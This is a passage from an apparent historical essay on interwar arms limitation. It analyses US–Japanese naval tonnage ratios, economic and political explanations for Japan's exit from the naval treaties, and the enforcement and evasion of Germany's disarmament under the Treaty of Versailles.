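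The United States had begun to expand its navy before Japan left the treaties. The Vinson-Trammell Act of March 1934 authorised the navy to build up to its treaty limits and to replace old ships. It specifically allowed one aircraft carrier of about 15,000 tons, 99,200 tons of destroyers and 35,530 tons of submarines. Grew hoped this programme would persuade Japan to compromise. It didn't exceed the ratio, but it began to provide the ships the United States needed to reach the advantage that the treaties allowed.

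In May 1938, Congress passed an act that allowed the American navy to exceed the old limits. Two more acts followed in June and July 1940, and the second added 1,325,000 tons. The table gives the total tonnage allowed under these laws, counting only ships not yet due for replacement.

| | Treaty limits, which the 1934 act adopted (tons) | After the 1938 act (tons) | After the 1940 acts (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
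| Capital ships | 525,000 | 660,000 | 1,045,000 |
| Aircraft carriers | 135,000 | 175,000 | 454,500 |
| Cruisers | 323,500 | 412,524 | 899,024 |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 228,000 | 478,000 |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 81,956 | 172,956 |
| Total | 1,186,200 | 1,557,480 | 3,049,480 |
| Japan's old treaty allowance as a share of the total | 64% | 49% | 25% |

The figure of 660,000 tons for capital ships includes an extra allowance for battleships larger than 35,000 tons. Not all of this expansion was a response to Japan. Germany had defeated France a month before the July 1940 act, and the Americans wanted a fleet for each ocean. The fall to 49% after the 1938 act is therefore a better guide than the fall to 25% to how much relative strength Japan might have lost by leaving the treaty. Grew reported that when Congress was considering a further increase in November 1939, a Japanese Foreign Office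 spokesman said that Japan could not "remain indifferent".

Japan expanded its fleet beyond the old treaty size. By December 1941 it had about 976,000 tons of warships in service, or 71% of the American total of 1,382,000. This was slightly above the ratio its planners had wanted since 1907, and the American fleet was divided between two oceans. But most of the ships Congress had authorised in 1940 were still years from completion. If Japan had kept its existing fleet and finished all four Yamato-class battleships, and the Americans had built everything they had authorised, the ratio would have fallen to about 40%. It would have been higher if Japan had built more ships, and lower if the Americans had kept old ones in service.

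The change was larger for new battleships alone. Between 1937 and 1940 the United States ordered 17, with a total planned displacement of about 780,000 tons. Japan's four Yamatos came to roughly 256,000 tons, or 33% of that. Both countries later cancelled or converted some of these ships, but the two Yamatos that Japan finished as battleships still had only 33% of the tonnage of the ten that the United States finished. To have 60% of American tonnage across all classes, the ratio it had rejected, Japan would have needed about 1.83 million tons of warships, nearly twice what it had when it attacked Pearl Harbor.

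## Did economic growth or resentment end the naval ratio?

A common explanation for the end of the naval treaties is economic growth. On this account, Japan industrialised so quickly that a ratio that suited it in 1922 no longer did by the mid-1930s. If so, the treaties failed because of the obstacle Chadefaux considers most important, which is that limiting weapons does not limit economic growth. This explanation is fairly easy to test with estimates of both countries' incomes between the wars.

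### Income and tonnage

O'Neil (2003), in *Interwar U.S. and Japanese National Product and Defense Expenditure*, compared the American and Japanese economies in two ways. The first uses estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison, who valued both countries' output at common prices, so that a haircut counts the same in Japan as in the United States. The second converts Japan's output at 45 cents to the yen, which O'Neil takes to be the yen's underlying value in trade. He considers the second measure a better guide to war-making potential because warships consist largely of steel, machinery and other goods that countries trade.

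| Japan as a share of the United States | 1922 | 1930 | 1934 | 1938 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income at common prices | 17% | 15% | 22% | 22% |
| The same, with Japan's colonies and, from 1932, Manchuria | 21% | 19% | 29% | 32% |
| Income at trade prices, Japan alone | 8% | 7% | 11% | 10% |
| Permitted tonnage of capital ships | 60% | 60% | 60% | No limit |
| Permitted tonnage of all classes | No limit | 64% | 64% | No limit |

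Japan's income never came near 60% of America's on any of these measures. To keep a fleet 60% as large as America's in 1922, Japan had to spend 3.5 times as large a share of its income on warships as the United States did, or eight times as large at trade prices. These figures suggest that the treaty held back the United States, the richer country, far more than Japan.

The comparison for steel is similar. In 1937 Japan made 6.2 million tons, 12% of American output. This percentage depends heavily on the state of the American economy. In the recession of 1938 American output fell to about 29 million tons, and Japan's 1937 output would have been 22% of that.

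The dates don't fit the common account either. Japan's income fell relative to America's between 1922 and 1930, while the naval opposition to the ratio was organising. It rose relative to America's over the next four years, but only about half of that rise came from Japanese growth, and the rest came from the American slump. If American income had stayed at its 1930 level, Japan's income in 1934 would have been 19% of America's, not 22%. By 1941, when the United States was rearming, the figure had fallen back to 19%.

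Industrial output is better evidence for the growth account. Bonfatti and O'Rourke (2014), in *Growth, Import Dependence and War*, put its growth between 1920 and 1938 at 6.7% a year in Japan and 1.2% in the United States. At those rates, the ratio of Japanese to American industrial output would have risen 2.6-fold, though from a very low level. If Japanese income as a share of American income had kept rising at its average pace from 1922 to 1938, it would have reached 60% in about 2002.

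Growth may also have mattered by making a large navy easier to afford. In 1921, at the height of the building race, Japan spent 2.9% of its national product on naval equipment and aircraft, a cost that frightened the cabinet. By 1934 the economy had grown by half, and the same spending, adjusted for prices, would have taken only 1.9%. Japan actually spent 1.6%. However, a new race against the Americans would have cost far more than the old one.

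### The ships Congress did not build

For most of the time the treaties were in force, the United States stayed well below the ceilings they set for it. Between 1923 and 1932 Congress authorised one aircraft carrier, 22 other surface ships and six submarines, according to Hoffman, a Marine Corps major who wrote about the treaties in 1991 while teaching history at the U.S. Naval Academy. Congress cut construction funding in 1931 and voted none for 1932 or 1933. The treaty also allowed the Americans to fortify Hawaii, but they spent almost nothing doing so.

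The fleets therefore often stood at a different ratio from the one on paper. The table combines Hoffman's figures with those in earlier sections.

| | Ships compared | Treaty ratio, Japan to United States | Actual ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1922 | Capital ships kept | 60% | 60% |
| 1927 | Modern cruisers, built or building | None | 138% |
| Early 1930 | Heavy cruisers, built or building | 60%, under the London Treaty | 136% |
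| Early 1934 | All classes, modern ships only | 64% | About 74% |
| 1936 | Aircraft carriers | 60% | More than 90% |
| December 1941 | All warships in service | None | 71% |

The figure for 1934 is an estimate. The Vinson-Trammell Act authorised about 150,000 more tons of ships to reach the treaty limits, so Congress had previously authorised only about 1,036,000 of the 1,186,200 tons allowed. Japan would have had 74% of that authorised American tonnage if it had filled its own quota. The gap in fighting strength was smaller, because the Americans still had many old destroyers that the treaty let them replace.

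Only battleships stayed close to the agreed ratio. In the early 1930s the United States had two-thirds more battleships than Japan and about 80% more heavy guns, according to StrategyPage's *An Overlooked Angle on the Naval Arms Limitation Treaties*.

Hoffman concludes that the treaties restrained Japan but not the United States. Congress had rejected an expansion of the fleet in 1919, before any treaty existed, and he thinks the United States, though richer than Japan, would have built no more without one. Japan built up to its carrier limit and might have built more without the treaties.

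He is persuasive about the mood in Congress, but he assumes that it would have stayed the same however much Japan built. The Americans did respond to Japan, though it took them years. Congress authorised fifteen cruisers after the Geneva conference failed. When the House took up the bill for a full treaty navy in January 1934, observers expected it to pass partly because of unrest in the Far East and Japan's preparations to ask for parity, according to the newspaper report *Full Strength*.

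Maurer and Maurer (2023) argue in *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition* that America's willingness to build warships made the Washington agreement possible. Austen Chamberlain, then Britain's finance minister, saw little doubt that the United States would "outstrip us in the race". Katō Tomosaburō thought it would outstrip Japan too. In the 1930s, they write, Japanese naval leaders decided that America's wealth would matter little if its politicians lacked the will to turn it into ships, and that it was therefore safe to leave the agreement.

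The argument explains the signing of the treaty better than its end. By the time Japan left, the United States was becoming more willing to build warships. The Senate passed the building bill by 65 votes to 18 in early 1934, Time reported. In late November its sponsor, Carl Vinson, promised money for five American ships for every three that Japan laid down if Tokyo insisted on wrecking the treaty (*Ratio Demands*). Japan gave notice a month later. Its admirals may have dismissed Vinson's promise as talk, since they had watched Congress refuse money for a decade. He was bargaining with a law and a promise rather than the fifteen unfinished capital ships that Hughes had in 1921.

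### What changed between 1930 and 1934

Japan accepted an unequal ratio in 1922 and again in 1930, and rejected one in 1934. A cause that was equally strong on all three occasions cannot explain the change by itself.

Resentment of the lower number is easy to document. The U.S. Naval Institute article argues that by 1936 years of negotiation had turned navies into "measuring sticks of safety and status". It adds that the British and Americans may have refused parity partly because they believed in their own racial superiority. In 1934 Japan's ambassador asked for the right to equal tonnage while promising that Japan would never use it, a request that is hard to explain by military need. But the 5:3 ratio was just as insulting in 1922. And until 1934 Japan's admirals had asked for 70%, which they defended on military grounds, though it too would have marked Japan as the lesser power.

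The Fleet Faction's takeover of the navy fits the dates better. In 1930 the emperor told Prime Minister Hamaguchi to make "every effort" to conclude a treaty, and the cabinet overruled the naval staff. By the end of 1934 the navy minister had retired many of the officers who had defended the compromise. The faction then ignored diplomats, and even generals, who warned that provoking an arms race was foolish. But the same officers had opposed the same ratio since 1921 and lost, so something must have weakened their opponents in the early 1930s.

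The Depression is one possible cause of the ratio's end. Japan returned to the gold standard in January 1930, just as the United States, its largest customer, was entering the slump. The New York price of raw silk, an important Japanese export, fell from about $5 a pound in 1929 to about $1.25 by mid-1932. The slump discredited the politicians who had tied Japan's prosperity to trade and good relations with the United States.

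The slump also changed what governments thought about spending. In 1922 Prime Minister Takahashi Korekiyo told parliament that the Washington conference would let Japan cut its military budget and "have a little surplus". He became finance minister at the end of 1931, took Japan off the gold standard, let the yen fall and ended the crisis by raising government spending. A treaty that saved money on warships had seemed good for the economy in the 1920s, but by the mid-1930s, according to the U.S. Naval Institute article, governments had come to see spending on warships as a way to restart growth.

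Hardship alone is a poor explanation for Japan's decision to give notice in 1934, because its economy had largely recovered. Real national product was a third higher than in 1930. The Depression probably damaged the treaties more by bringing down their defenders than by making Japan desperate in 1934.

Japan's expansion in China may also have helped end the ratio. Some army officers had concluded that Japan could be secure only if it controlled its own raw materials, and the seizure of Manchuria was a step towards that control. The seizure also made war with the United States look more likely, and Katō Kanji's case against the ratio had always depended on the assumption that such a war was likely.

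However, Japan did not need a larger navy to take Manchuria. It took the region while the ratio was in force, and no British or American fleet tried to stop it. Later, the war in China took resources away from the fleet. According to O'Neil's figures, the navy's share of Japan's spending on equipment and aircraft for the army and navy fell from about three-quarters in 1936 to a quarter in 1938, a year into the war. Japan started this land war six months after the treaties expired, which it would hardly have chosen to do if it had left them mainly to win a naval race.

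The last possible cause is new technology, above all aircraft. Katō Tomosaburō had accepted a 60% ratio because an American fleet without bases in the western Pacific would arrive weakened. By the mid-1930s the United States was planning carriers and submarines with twice the range of their predecessors, which reduced the protection that distance gave Japan. Japan's proposal to abolish carriers is consistent with concern about losing that protection.

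Few admirals acted as if aircraft had made the battleship ratio pointless. According to Hoffman, the American navy's general board asked for carriers through the 1920s but ranked them last on its list and modernising battleships first. From 1934 the navy asked for many more battleships than carriers. The Japanese navy pressed for its share of battleship tonnage and then began building the two largest battleships ever built. Hoffman argues that the treaties had pushed navies towards aircraft. For example, the Americans converted two battlecruisers that they would otherwise have had to scrap into the carriers Lexington and Saratoga.

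The economic figures are therefore strong evidence against the idea that Japan outgrew its share, and the dates show that resentment over status was not enough by itself to end the ratio. The figures cannot separate the effects of the Fleet Faction's takeover of the navy, the Depression and the expansion in China, because all three happened between 1930 and 1934 and each reinforced the others. The slump discredited the civilian parties, the army's success in Manchuria showed that officers could defy a cabinet, and both made it harder to resist the Fleet Faction. The takeover is the most likely immediate cause, because it decided who would speak for the navy in 1934. If Hamaguchi's allies had still run the Navy Ministry, Japan might well have bargained for 65 or 70% instead of demanding parity.

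### Why the weaker state attacked

Japan attacked Pearl Harbor seven years after giving notice that it would leave the naval treaty, and the causes of the notice may not explain the attack. The attack is also hard to explain with the models of Fearon and Powell, in which a strong but declining state attacks a rising one that would rather wait. Japan attacked in 1941 although it was the weaker state and its economy had been growing faster than that of the United States for a decade.

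Bonfatti and O'Rourke solve the puzzle by adding imports. Their model has a leading industrial country, a follower that is catching up and a third country that sells raw materials. Each period the leader and the follower build armies and either divide something that both want or fight over it. Both industry and armies need raw materials, and the follower has too few of its own. If it can keep importing during a war, its chance of winning is

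y / (y + Y),

where y is the size of its industry and Y the size of the leader's. Its growth makes it stronger, and the leader may attack before it catches up, as in the older models.

The result changes if the leader can blockade the follower. The follower's wartime army then depends on its domestic raw materials, x. When that shortage limits the army, the follower's chance of winning is proportional to

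√(x × y),

with x and y both measured relative to the leader's growth. Suppose the follower starts with a 30% chance of winning, its industry grows 50% faster than the leader's over the period, and its domestic raw materials fall by half on the same scale. Without a blockade its chance rises to 39%. With one it falls to 26%, because √(0.5 × 1.5) is about 0.87. A country can therefore become richer and weaker at the same time, and it may prefer to fight early. Even if its chance of winning holds steady, each year of growth makes a blockade more painful for its consumers, which is a further reason not to wait.

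Japan fits the description well. On the eve of the war it produced only 17% of the iron ore and 20% of the crude oil it used, and in 1936 two-thirds of its oil came from the United States. Bonfatti and O'Rourke also show that the follower may attack the supplier of raw materials first, as Japan did in Manchuria, China and South-East Asia, and that this can provoke the leader into war. Conquest did not quickly end Japan's dependence on imports, because the war in China increased its need for Western materials. Bonfatti and O'Rourke present the mechanism as one factor among many and say that wars of this kind are too rare for statistical tests.

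Monteiro and Debs (2018) give a different reason for the attack in *An Economic Theory of War*. In their model, the weaker state invests in production. The stronger state then uses its control of resources and markets to take part of the proceeds, leaving only as much as the weaker state could expect to gain by fighting. A weaker state with a 30% chance of winning a war keeps roughly 30% of what it produces, so it has little reason to invest. War is costly, but the winner can then invest freely and keep everything it produces.

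To see the size of the loss, suppose an investment of I produces 2√I and costs I. The best investment is 1, which yields a net gain of 1. A state that expects to keep a share p of the output invests only p², and the net gain for the two countries together falls to 2p − p². That is 0.84 for p = 0.6 but only 0.51 for p = 0.3. In the two-period version of the model, with next period's gains valued at 0.9 of today's, war breaks out if its combined cost to both sides is below 0.08 per period when p = 0.6, or below 0.23 when p = 0.3. The weaker the state, the more is lost under peace and the more a war can cost before both sides prefer peace. Even a rising state may attack, because the loss depends on how weak it will be in the next period, not on whether it will be stronger than it is now.

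Monteiro and Debs point out that Japan's economy was still only 23% the size of America's in 1940, up from 15% in 1929. When Japan moved into southern Indochina in July 1941, the United States stopped selling it oil. Japan then had to choose between economic decline and a war it would probably lose.

Their account is convincing for the summer of 1941 but much less so for the years before. Japanese industry grew rapidly while buying American oil and scrap metal, so American power over trade did little to hold it back. The United States imposed the embargo because Japan was conquering its neighbours and because Washington feared Japan would join Germany in attacking the Soviet Union, not to punish ordinary growth.

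A simpler explanation, which needs neither model, is that the American building laws of 1940 meant Japan's fleet would soon fall far behind. Measured in ships, Japan was a declining state with a temporary advantage, as Fearon's argument requires. Maurer and Maurer describe the attack as a jump through a "window of opportunity". The figures cannot separate this motive from the fear of running out of oil, because both gave Japan the same reason to hurry.

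In Monteiro and Debs's model, a low ceiling on the weaker party is dangerous in itself, because it leaves that party less able to resist economic pressure. A generous ratio like Japan's 60% should help, and so should trade rules that make it expensive for the stronger party to cut off supplies. In Bonfatti and O'Rourke's model, the ratio matters less than the power to blockade, which they consider impossible to share because "a navy is either dominant, or it is not". The Washington Treaty is a partial counterexample, since it left Japan dominant in its own waters and the Americans in theirs.

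In their model, the leader might gain by giving up its power to blockade, but only if the follower's dependence on imports is growing fast and its economy is not catching up too quickly. If it is, giving up the blockade would make the follower strong enough that the leader would attack. A treaty could instead guarantee the follower's supplies, but the supplier would have to keep that promise in a crisis. The naval treaties contained no such guarantee, and a tonnage ratio could not have replaced one because the United States could stop selling oil without using warships.

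## The disarmament of Germany, 1919 to 1927

The Treaty of Versailles set military limits on Germany with no expiry date and gave it no right to withdraw, whereas Japan could leave the naval treaties by giving two years' notice. The Allies offered one way to relax the limits. Once Germany had joined the League of Nations, the League might agree to change the weapons the German army could have, according to the U.S. State Department's notes to the treaty.

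### The permitted forces

The treaty limited Germany to seven infantry and three cavalry divisions, with at most 100,000 men, including no more than 4,000 officers. The army could be used only to keep order at home and guard the frontiers. Germany had to dissolve the Great General Staff, which had planned its wars, and could have no tanks, poison gas, military aircraft or submarines. The army could keep 204 field guns and 84 light howitzers, according to German History in Documents and Images' *The Destruction of Heavy Weaponry*. Germany had ended the war with about 5,000 heavy guns.

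The U.S. State Department's *Section II.—Naval clauses* describes a navy of 15,000 men, with six old battleships, six light cruisers, twelve destroyers and twelve torpedo boats in service. Germany could replace a battleship only after twenty years, and only with a ship of 10,000 tons or less. The Washington Treaty later let its signatories build battleships three and a half times as large.

Germany could keep no troops west of the Rhine or within 50 kilometres of its eastern bank. Article 42 of the treaty, in the copy published by the French Senate, also banned fortifications there. A French army could therefore reach much of the Ruhr, Germany's main coal and steel district, without meeting German soldiers. Chadefaux counts this zone among his examples of states bargaining over power itself, although Germany had little say in the terms. Allied troops would also occupy the west bank and leave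 in stages, five, ten and fifteen years after the treaty came into force.

Soldiers had to volunteer for twelve years and new officers for twenty-five. The Allies wanted to stop Germany from building a reserve by training one group of men after another and sending them home. TribLive's *What arms inspections wrought* recounts an alternative proposal to let Germany train 200,000 conscripts a year, but critics objected that this would produce two million trained men in ten years. With twelve-year volunteers, about 8,000 men would finish their service each year. Article 174 of the treaty also allowed early discharges of up to 5% of the army a year, so at most 13,000 men could leave annually, or 130,000 in ten years.

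How strong 100,000 men made Germany depended on the size of its neighbours' armies. Burns and Urquidi (1968), in *Disarmament in Perspective*, a study for the American arms control agency, give these figures for 1929:

| | Size of army | Germany's 100,000 men as a share |
|---|---|---|
| France, in Europe only | More than 350,000 | 29% |
| France, with North Africa | About 550,000 | 18% |
| Poland | More than 250,000 | 40% |
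| Czechoslovakia | 100,000 in summer, 140,000 in winter | 71 to 100% |
| Britain, without troops in India | More than 400,000 | 25% |

France and Poland, allies on opposite sides of Germany, together had six soldiers in Europe for every German one. Yet Germany had about 63 million people in the mid-1920s and France about 40 million. Germany had one soldier for every 630 inhabitants, and France, counting only its troops in Europe, had one for every 115. German industry had also come through the war largely undamaged, because most of the fighting in the west took place in France and Belgium. Under Article 45 of the Treaty of Versailles, Germany had to hand over the Saar coal mines, partly to compensate France for the French mines wrecked in the war.

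The naval ratio gave Japan a much larger share of warships than its economy could have secured in a naval race. The Treaty of Versailles did the opposite to Germany, limiting its army to less than a third the size of France's even though Germany had more people and more industry. The victors would have to enforce this limit continuously, since Germany could exceed it as soon as they stopped.

### Who had to disarm next

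The preamble linked Germany's limits to general disarmament, and the German government read this as a bargain under which the limits would become unjust, and perhaps void, if the other powers did not disarm too. Germany had asked for peace on the basis of President Wilson's Fourteen Points, the fourth of which called for every nation to reduce its arms to the lowest level consistent with domestic safety. Burns and Urquidi agree that this implied a mutual obligation.

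The Allies treated general disarmament as a hope, not a condition. They had insisted that Germany disarm first because, in their view, it had forced other countries to build up their armaments. Their reading was legally stronger, since the preamble gave no figure or date for any country but Germany. But the Allies had also called German disarmament the "first steps" towards a general reduction, which led people to expect more. Burns and Urquidi think this did much to prepare the British and American public for Germany's eventual rejection of the limits.

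### How the inspections worked

The Allies set up separate control commissions for the army, the navy and the air force. The largest, the Inter-Allied Military Control Commission, had 337 officers and about 700 other soldiers under a French general, Charles Nollet. Its members could go anywhere in Germany as often as they liked, according to the U.S. State Department's *Section IV.—Inter-Allied Commissions of Control*. Germany had to pay for the commissions' work, and the military commission alone cost it 21.8 million gold marks.

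The German government had to tell the inspectors where its arms depots and factories were. The inspectors chose where the army would hand over its weapons, and then watched German workers destroy them. The inspectors could not issue orders or punish anyone. If a factory refused to admit them, they had to complain to the Conference of Ambassadors, a weekly meeting of Allied diplomats in Paris, or to the heads of government. Their authority covered only the clauses with a deadline, about half of the total. The treaty left unclear who would supervise permanent bans, such as the one on importing weapons.

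The inspectors started late because the treaty did not come into force until January 1920, almost seven months after Germany signed it. In the meantime, civilians acquired hundreds of thousands of weapons, and armed private groups formed, which no treaty yet prohibited.

The inspectors also had to decide what counted as "war material". General Morgan, a British member of the Commission, wondered whether the term included a field kitchen, or a forged but undrilled block of gun steel. Factories could turn nitrogen compounds into fertiliser or gunpowder. Another British general, Francis Bingham, reported that the machines for making sporting and military rifles were practically the same.

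A German liaison officer had to accompany each visit. Some of these officers failed to turn up, which gave the head of a barracks or factory an excuse to keep the gate closed. Others said they needed permission from a higher authority. In the autumn of 1922, crowds stoned Allied cars at Ingolstadt and Passau. Patea & Waverley Press' *Disarming Germany* (1925) quotes Morgan's account of officers who had hot soup thrown over them in one barracks, and of two officers whom police at Stettin threw down the steps of the building they had come to inspect. Bingham insisted that such incidents were abnormal and that the work as a whole had gone smoothly.

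### What they destroyed

By 27 May 1920, Germany had surrendered 23,877 guns and gun barrels, of which 9,102 had been destroyed, according to Hansard (1920). By July 1922 the total had risen to 33,484, and all but 74 had been destroyed, according to Hansard (1922). The Germans had destroyed another 6,051 unfinished guns before the inspectors arrived. The final list also included 37 million artillery shells, 87,240 machine guns and 920 tons of poison gas cylinders, according to TribLive. *Disarming Germany*, a December 1924 newspaper report on Papers Past, puts the number of rifles at 4.5 million.

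The same report describes the Krupp works at Essen, which had made a gun every hour near the end of the war and now made sewing machines and farm machinery. The inspectors had forced such changes across the country. By 1924 they had visited nearly 7,000 factories and cleared 6,920 to reopen for civilian work. Demolishing everything that could make weapons would have levelled much of German industry, so the inspectors concentrated on specialised equipment such as gun lathes and shell presses. Bingham admitted that Germany could convert the factories back in a war.

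No one can say what percentage of German weapons the inspectors destroyed, because Germany never gave them a reliable list of what it had at the armistice. Nollet said they had destroyed more weapons than Germany had at the start of the war.

### The Ruhr and Locarno

In January 1923, France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr because Germany had fallen behind on reparations, the payments it owed for war damage. Occupation was the Allies' strongest sanction, and using it to collect money disrupted the disarmament inspections. Germany refused to cooperate with any inspection that included French or Belgian officers, and after three visits without them, the British declined to continue alone. Regular inspections did not resume until September 1924.

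Over the next six weeks, the inspectors made almost 800 visits. They found that Germany had revived the General Staff under another name and was training short-term recruits. They estimated the army's effective strength at 180,000 men or more and reported that early discharges had reached 25% of its strength, when only 5% was permitted. The Commission accused Germany of "dissimulation" in its report, according to the Auckland Star's *Arms in Germany* (1925). It also reported that German armament was, with few exceptions, as strong as in 1922, according to Papers Past's *Germany's Rifle Stores*. Almost all of the surrendered guns had already gone by the summer of 1922, so this charge was less serious than it sounds.

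The Allies had planned to leave the northern part of the occupied Rhineland, around Cologne, in January 1925. They stayed because of these findings, and in June they sent Germany a list of thirteen violations. France wanted complete compliance before it gave up any territory, but Britain was satisfied with substantial progress.

The Locarno agreements of October 1925 made a compromise easier. Germany, France and Belgium promised to respect their common borders and the demilitarised zone, and Britain and Italy guaranteed the promise. Britain's commitment to French security made the details of German disarmament less urgent for France. Germany also had something to gain by complying. Krupp began to demolish its great gunmaking plants on 20 October, and in November an Allied committee under the French marshal Ferdinand Foch reported that only three disputes remained. The Allies left Cologne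 by the end of January 1926, before Germany had settled those disputes.

During 1926 the Commission found that Germany was modernising its eastern fortresses, and complaints about short-term recruits resumed. Britain nevertheless wanted to end the inspections, and the Commission withdrew on 31 January 1927. Foch announced that Germany had fully complied. Time's *Momentous Transition* disputed this ("That is not true") but added that Germany had disarmed far enough to make France safe. In the last dispute, the Allies wanted Germany to demolish 88 of its new eastern fortifications, Germany offered 20, and they settled on 28. Foreign experts confirmed by mid-1927 that Germany had demolished those 28. The League could now order inspections but never did.

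### What Germany hid

Hans von Seeckt, who commanded the army from 1920 to 1926, distributed the old General Staff's work among several offices. The most important was the Truppenamt, or troop office, with sections for operations, organisation, intelligence and training. The Allies called it an illegal general staff. The historian Harold Gordon, cited by Burns and Urquidi, doubts this and argues that even an army of 100,000 men needed such an office. The disguise was poor in any case, since British intelligence found a section called "Generalstab", or general staff, in the ministry's telephone directory.

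Paramilitary groups were far larger than the army. The Orgesch had about 320,000 members and 240,000 rifles in 1921, though it had declined by late 1923. The Black Reichswehr, secret army units disguised as labour troops, had between 20,000 and 80,000 men. The government disbanded it in 1923 after one of its leaders attempted a coup. Seeckt distrusted many of the paramilitary groups because they threatened the army's control of armed force, but he used them to guard the Polish border. In 1930 the British General Staff thought that Germany's associations could supply two million partly trained men. These men might have filled the ranks of a larger army, but most had no heavy weapons and little experience of working in large units.

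In February 1927, less than a month after the inspectors left, General Wilhelm Heye told the German cabinet what the army had hidden. The table compares his figures with what Germany had lost under Allied control.

| | Destroyed | Hidden in 1927 | Hidden as a share of destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artillery pieces | 33,410 | 675 | 2% |
| Machine guns | 87,240 | 12,000 | 14% |
| Rifles | 4,500,000 | 350,000 | 8% |

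The hidden artillery was a serious violation, amounting to more than twice the 288 guns the treaty allowed. But Heye said the army had only enough ammunition for one day's battle. It also had almost no tanks, trained pilots or gas weapons. From 1925 the army planned to expand to 21 divisions, or about 300,000 men, in a war, but its supply office thought there were too few weapons and prepared for only 16 divisions.

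Germany kept up its knowledge of banned weapons by working abroad. In 1922 Krupp set up a Dutch company to design submarines. A shipyard in Spain later built a 750-ton boat and one in Finland built 250-ton boats, and these became models for German submarines of the 1930s. Aircraft makers opened branches in Sweden, Switzerland and Denmark, and Krupp tested artillery at the Bofors works in Sweden. Burns and Urquidi think some of this was a lawful way around the treaty, because private firms did the work outside Germany, even though the armed forces helped to pay.

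The German army itself was active in the Soviet Union, where inspectors could not go. It opened an airfield at Lipetsk in 1924 and trained nearly 100 observers there by 1930 and about 120 fighter pilots by 1933. From 1929, German officers learned to use tanks at Kama, near Kazan. A gas factory near Samara failed, partly because the Soviet side complained that the Germans were withholding information. Parts of this collaboration became public in 1926, but the Allies did not end it.

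These activities gave Germany trained specialists and tested designs but very few weapons. In 1931 it had ten tanks and 70 military aircraft. Colonel Marshall-Cornwall, the British military attaché in Berlin, described anti-tank guns whose carriages, shields and sights were real but whose barrels were wooden. The army could have fitted steel barrels in a few hours, if it had them.

The army's most useful preparation for expansion was to train many of its soldiers to lead others, which was legal. Volunteers served for twelve years, a rule meant to stop Germany from building a reserve of ordinary soldiers, and this gave the army time to train them as leaders. It could also choose the best recruits. Even so, when Germany did expand its army, it was badly short of trained staff officers.

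Burns and Urquidi conclude from captured German records that the inspectors and later the attachés missed no important evasion, though they note that people who break treaties may avoid recording their violations. Berenice Carroll, a historian they cite, found that illegal rearmament did not speed up noticeably after the inspectors left. The treaty's limits were part of German law, money was short, and governments that wanted better terms from the Allies had reason to be careful. Before 1933, these restraints apparently mattered about as much as the presence of foreign officers.

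### The pocket battleship

In the late 1920s, Germany began to replace its old battleships with the Deutschland class. The treaty limited each new ship to 10,000 tons but set no limit on the size of its guns. German designers used electric welding in place of heavy rivets and fitted diesel engines for long range. Their design allowed for six 11-inch guns and a speed of 26 knots. Germany declared the ship at 10,000 tons, but the first one was about 600 tons heavier.

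The Deutschland fell between the Washington Treaty's cruisers and its battleships, with the declared weight of a cruiser but guns far larger than a cruiser was allowed. Its six 11-inch guns fired shells of about 660 pounds each, so together they could fire almost 4,000 pounds at once, twice as much as a cruiser with eight 8-inch guns. Most battleships could sink the Deutschland but were too slow to catch it. Cruisers were fast enough, at over 32 knots, but a single cruiser would probably lose the fight.

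Under the Washington definition, any ship with 11-inch guns was a capital ship whatever its weight, so a signatory that copied the German design would have had to count it against its battleship allowance. Germany had not signed the treaty, but its ship upset the arrangement among those that had. In 1932, France began building the Dunkerque, a fast battleship of 26,500 tons with 13-inch guns, to hunt the new German ships. Two years later, Italy began building two battleships of 35,000 tons.

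Germany built only three Deutschland-class ships, a small force and fewer than the eight armoured ships it could have had, counting two in reserve. The class still shows a weakness of limits on weight. The victors had expected a limit of 10,000 tons to allow only a coastal defence ship, but within about a decade engineers had designed a long-range raider of almost the same weight.

### Too harsh, or too weakly enforced?

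British officers tended to blame the terms. Marshall-Cornwall wrote in early 1932 that "petty restrictions engender petty evasions" and compared Germany to a boiler without a safety valve. He admitted that the limits had stopped Germany from threatening its neighbours, but thought it unwise to keep them forever. On this view, the Allies lost goodwill by arguing over field kitchens and wooden guns, and the rules were hard to defend because only Germany had to obey them.

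French officers blamed German bad faith and British reluctance to punish it. At a conference in June 1920, Foch wanted the Allies to condemn Germany's "bad faith", but Prime Minister Lloyd George had the phrase changed to "lack of goodwill". The inspectors also disagreed. One section reported passive obstruction, while Bingham thought most Germans wanted to finish disarming but were held back by disorder.

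The results of Allied pressure provide a partial test.

| Date | What the Allies did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| April 1920 | France, with Belgian support, occupied Frankfurt and other towns | Britain and Italy dissociated themselves |
| July 1920 | All agreed to give Germany until January 1921, on conditions | The army reached 100,000 men, but much else was late |
| May 1921 | All threatened to occupy the Ruhr | By August Germany had met most of the terms |
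| January 1923 | France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr | Inspections stopped and evasion became more systematic |
| Late 1925 | All offered to leave Cologne | Germany settled most of the thirteen violations |

Germany complied most when the Allies acted together, whether to threaten or to make an offer. The effect of Allied unity is difficult to isolate, because the ultimatum of 1921 and the occupation of 1923 also concerned reparations, and by 1925 the German foreign minister, Gustav Stresemann, had his own reasons for wanting a settlement. But the sequence of events makes it hard to argue that the terms were impossible to carry out. *German Disarmament After World War I* (Shuster 2006) goes further and argues that the inspections succeeded, because they reduced Germany's ability to threaten others, and the numbers for the 1920s support this view.

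Milder terms might have lasted longer. In April 1920 Germany asked for a permanent army of 200,000 men, which would have been only 57% of the size of France's European army in 1929. The British would have found such a limit easier to defend. However, it would have given Germany twice as many trained soldiers to expand from, and German governments would probably have kept objecting to any limit that applied to them alone. The treaty's harshness seems to have weakened the limits mainly by persuading the British that they were not worth a fight with Germany or a quarrel with France.

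The Allies also gave up their easiest sanction, which was to keep their troops in the Rhineland if Germany violated the treaty. They had done this at Cologne in 1925. The last troops left in June 1930, almost five years early. After that, France could enforce the limits only by invading Germany, which had more people and more industry than France.

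## Germany's demand for equality and the 35 percent naval agreement

The World Disarmament Conference opened in Geneva on 2 February 1932, with delegations from 61 states. Germany claimed equality of rights there, meaning that it should have to obey only arms limits that also bound other countries. It based this claim on the preamble to the arms limits in the Treaty of Versailles.

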